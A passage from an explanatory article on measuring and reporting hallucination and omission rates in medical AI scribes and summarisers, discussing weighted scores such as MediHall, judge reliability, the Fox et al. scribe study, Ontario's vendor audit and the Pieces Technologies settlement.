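| Major omissions | 14, in 12 notes | 4, in 4 notes |
| Judge's flags that clinicians overturned | 12 of 32 | 4 of 24 |
| Errors found in 200 claims the judge had passed | 0 | 0 |

The intervals differ because B's errors cluster. When all notes have the same number of claims, the standard error of the rate is

s√n ÷ N,

where n is the number of notes, N is the number of claims, and s is the standard deviation of the number of unsupported claims per note. Two of A's notes have two unsupported claims and 16 have one, so s is 0.45 and the standard error is 0.45 percentage points. B has four unsupported claims in each of five notes, which nearly doubles both figures. A calculation that treated all 1,000 claims as independent would give 1.1% to 2.9% for both systems. With only five affected notes, even the wider interval for B is rough.

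The last row shows no errors in a sample of 200, but there could still be about a dozen missed errors among all the claims the judge passed. Twelve more errors would raise either system's rate to 3.2%.

Some decisions would be the same for both systems. Doctors would have to read every note before signing it, because both systems make major errors. Both systems would also meet a contract that capped the measured rate at 3%.

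A hospital that allowed at most five major unsupported claims per 1,000 would accept A, which has two, and reject B, which has 12. If it instead allowed at most five major omissions per 100 notes, it would accept B and reject A. If B's five bad notes all came from phone calls with an interpreter, the hospital could have doctors write the notes for those calls and use B for everything else. This wouldn't work for A because its errors are spread too widely.

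### Scores that combine the grades

A buyer may still want a single number. The usual method is to give each grade a weight, multiply each weight by the number of claims with that grade, and divide the total by the number of claims:

score = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … ) ÷ N.

Suppose each minor error adds 1 point to a model's score and each major error adds more, so a lower score is better. If every claim without full support counts as an error, model A has 96 minor errors and 4 major ones, and model B has 45 minor and 15 major.

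| Points for a major error | System A | System B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.108 | 0.090 | B |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.195 | A |
| 10, with major omissions included | 0.276 | 0.235 | B |

All three rows use the same notes, but the ranking changes when the penalty for a major error is about 4.6 points, and changes back when the score includes omissions.

An early medical example is the MediHall score, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, introduced with a benchmark called Med-HallMark. The benchmark tests models that answer questions about medical images or write reports on them. Each answer, or each sentence of a report, gets one of six scores:

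| Category | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Naming the wrong organ | 0.0 |
| Critical | Naming the wrong kind of disease | 0.2 |
| Attribute | Giving the wrong size or location | 0.4 |
| Prompt-induced | Accepting a false premise in the question | 0.6 |
| Minor | Naming the wrong type of scan | 0.8 |
| Correct | | 1.0 |

A report's MediHall score is the average of its sentences' scores. A ten-sentence report with one catastrophic error therefore scores 0.9, the same as one with five minor errors. The score can also make a model's answers seem better than they are. The model XrayGPT answered only 2% of the questions correctly but scored 0.36.

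Accuracy is the same kind of score with a weight of zero for every hallucination, so the published results show how changing the weights can affect a ranking. The model mPLUG-Owl2 scored higher than LLaVA1.5-13b on accuracy (24% against 23%) but lower on MediHall (0.50 against 0.51), though both differences are too small to matter.

The weights are also hard to justify clinically. They rise in equal steps, so a model that mistakes one organ for another loses only five times as many points as one that misnames the type of scan. The prompt-induced category describes how an error arose instead of how much harm it could do. In one example, the model was asked how to treat kidney stones supposedly visible on a scan that didn't show the kidneys. It replied with a harmless remark about diagnosing kidney stones and scored 0.6. By the category's definition, a reply that recommended surgery could have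 scored the same.

The clinicians and patients affected by the errors should choose the weights before anyone sees the results. A developer has an interest in weights that favor its own product. Users can also reasonably disagree about the weights. A clinic where doctors write their own medication lists might worry less about drugs missing from the note than an emergency department that relies on it. If the counts appear beside the score, each can apply its own weights.

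### A detailed report on commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the kind of report described above. The team ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors in 12 separate passes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed 5,898 suspected errors, with instructions to reject any they could reasonably defend, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 of the suspected errors remained.

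At least one of these verified errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes, and a verified omission appeared in 15.4%. Of the 617 errors that received a severity grade, 476 were critical, meaning they could plausibly affect care or safety. Fox and colleagues emphasize the share of notes because the 12 passes often found the same error more than once. By one estimate, the 618 findings represented about 265 distinct errors.

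Their intervals allow for notes on the same consultation not being independent. This barely changes the interval for the share of notes with an error (27.0% to 35.6%, compared with 27.6% to 35.3% if the notes are treated as independent), but it doubles the width of the interval for the share of suspected errors that remained after review.

The most useful part of the study is a test of how much the result depends on the reviewer. The researchers took 115 of the notes and compared four ways of reviewing the same suspected errors:

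| Reviewer and instructions | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third to settle disagreements | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 96.5% |

Here "strict" means reluctant to count something as an error. The lenient instructions were to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. Switching Claude Opus 5 from the strict instructions to the lenient ones, with nothing else changed, more than tripled the share of notes with an error.

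The headline rate of 31.3% is probably too low by a clinician's standards. One physician upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and a second clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. However, the scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented the invented names, sexes and dates among the errors. Without these, the rate falls to 24.8% and a different scribe has the worst result. Fox and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the products.

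A report also needs to state how often the automatic judge was wrong, because those mistakes can make up much of the count. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes an audit of 606 automatic flags, of which 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were the judge's mistakes, and 87 involved differences between sources or guideline versions. Counting all 606 flags would have more than doubled the hallucination rate. Where nobody has checked the flags, a plain warning helps. *CuraView*, for example, describes its 29% rate for Meditron-7B as a "model-based screening estimate" and not a clinically validated one.

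Some companies now publish more than one figure. In a company preprint cited by Fox and colleagues, Bergman and colleagues report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2%. Other company figures are harder to interpret. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that advertised capturing 90.2% of relevant information but counted only major or critical gaps as failures.

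### Two figures of 45%

News reports can omit both the unit and the scale. In July 2026, NeuronFeed ran a headline figure of 45% and reported that nearly half of the content in AI-written summaries of clinical trials had no support in the trial data. The underlying study, by Williams (2026) in *Faithful by Design*, contains no such rate.

Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The study judged them in two ways:

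| | Automatic check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | DeBERTa-v3-small, a small model that estimates whether one text supports another | One annotator |
| Sample | 1,800 summaries | 51 summaries |
| Unit | Sentence | Summary |
| Scale or cutoff | Supported if the estimated probability is above 0.5 | 1 for a clear violation, 2 for a minor issue, 3 for full faithfulness |

The news report relied on the human check, in which the mean score for unsupported claims was 1.55 out of 3. That mean does not show what share of the content was unsupported. It could come from 23 summaries with a score of 1 and 28 with a score of 2, or from 37 with a score of 1 and 14 with a score of 3. Clear violations, which score 1, could therefore affect between 45% and 73% of the 51 summaries. The lower figure happens to match the headline, but it counts whole summaries, and a long summary might contain just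 one unsupported claim.

The automatic check can't supply the missing rate either. Its average support score had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams also tested a system that gave the models related research abstracts, which raised the share of sentences that passed the check by 1.3 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant but small, and the check seems unable to detect the most common problem in the summaries.

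Another 45% figure comes from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which examined how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, chose 20 approved vendors of AI scribes. Each vendor's scribe had written notes from the same two simulated recordings. Medical evaluators found hallucinations in notes from nine of the 20 vendors, so the 45% is a share of vendors, not of notes or claims. If every note had the same independent chance of containing a hallucination, 45% of vendors would correspond to about 26% of notes.

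The choice of threshold had an even larger effect on omissions. Scribes from 17 of the 20 vendors (85%) missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and scribes from six (30%) missed them in both. The audit's summary graphic shows only the lower figure.

Supply Ontario also combined its criteria into a weighted score. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for any single criterion, so a vendor with no points for accuracy could still have been approved. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended larger weights and minimum scores for accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario rejected the larger weights but accepted minimum scores, although it described them only as a way to emphasize security and privacy. A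 minimum score for accuracy would matter more than a larger weight, because vendors could then no longer make up for unreliable notes with points for their presence in Ontario.

The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the hallucinations happened in testing and not during medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The recordings did come from testing, but all 20 vendors won approval after those tests. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the bigger problem was the agency's reliance on unverified information from vendors.

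Fox and colleagues report that NHS England requires organizations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions before adopting a scribe, and to keep auditing their own notes. They found no official standard for calculating that rate in Britain, Australia or the United States.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

In Texas, advertised hallucination rates led to legal action. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit.

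In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. Healthcare Dive reports that Paxton had called the company's hallucination figures "likely inaccurate". He alleged that they may have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement.

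If Pieces advertises a metric such as a hallucination rate, its settlement with the Texas Attorney General requires it to disclose how the metric is defined and calculated, according to the law firm Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces paid no money under the settlement, which lasts five years, but the company told HIPAA Journal that the Attorney General could rescind it on request after one.

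Definitions matter a lot at such low rates. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 in total. If the rate were per claim and each summary had ten claims, the total would be 540.

Such a low rate is also very hard to verify. An evaluator would need to check about 300,000 independent units without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. A judge who wrongly flagged only one unit in 10,000 would report a rate ten times the advertised limit even if the software made no severe errors.

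### When a single label or rate is enough

A yes-or-no label is enough when every flag leads to the same action. If any unsupported claim sends a note back to the doctor, the label doesn't need to show whether the transcript contradicts the claim or just doesn't mention it. The grades become useful when there are more flagged notes than doctors can review, because someone then has to decide which to read first.

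A single rate can be enough to track one unchanged system, provided that the source, cutoff, unit, judge and mix of patients also stay the same. A rise from 2% to 4% between two months is then a useful warning even if the judge is somewhat inaccurate, since its mistakes probably affect both months similarly. But a hospital may not know whether the system has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes. The rate can also stay the same while the errors become more serious. If an update made System A behave like System B, the rate would stay at 2% while major unsupported claims rose from two to 12.

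Some of the extra detail takes little extra work to report, because an evaluator who has labeled every claim already knows which notes contain errors and only has to publish the count. Automated review can also be cheap. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls for 565 notes, or less than a dollar per note, though that excludes staff time and the work of playing recordings to the scribes in real time. With real patients, a hospital would also need data agreements with the model companies, because their models would process complete transcripts and notes.

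A small evaluation may not be precise enough to choose between products. The sample of 115 notes gave an interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, which Fox and colleagues say is too wide to distinguish between two scribes whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

Omissions and clinical consequences are the most expensive to assess, because clinicians have to read whole transcripts and make judgments they may disagree on. When a physician graded the severity of 20 missing facts using Fox and colleagues' written criteria, 14 grades matched the models' and the other six were one level away. A hospital with a small budget could have clinicians rate the severity of flagged claims only and check a random sample of notes for omissions.
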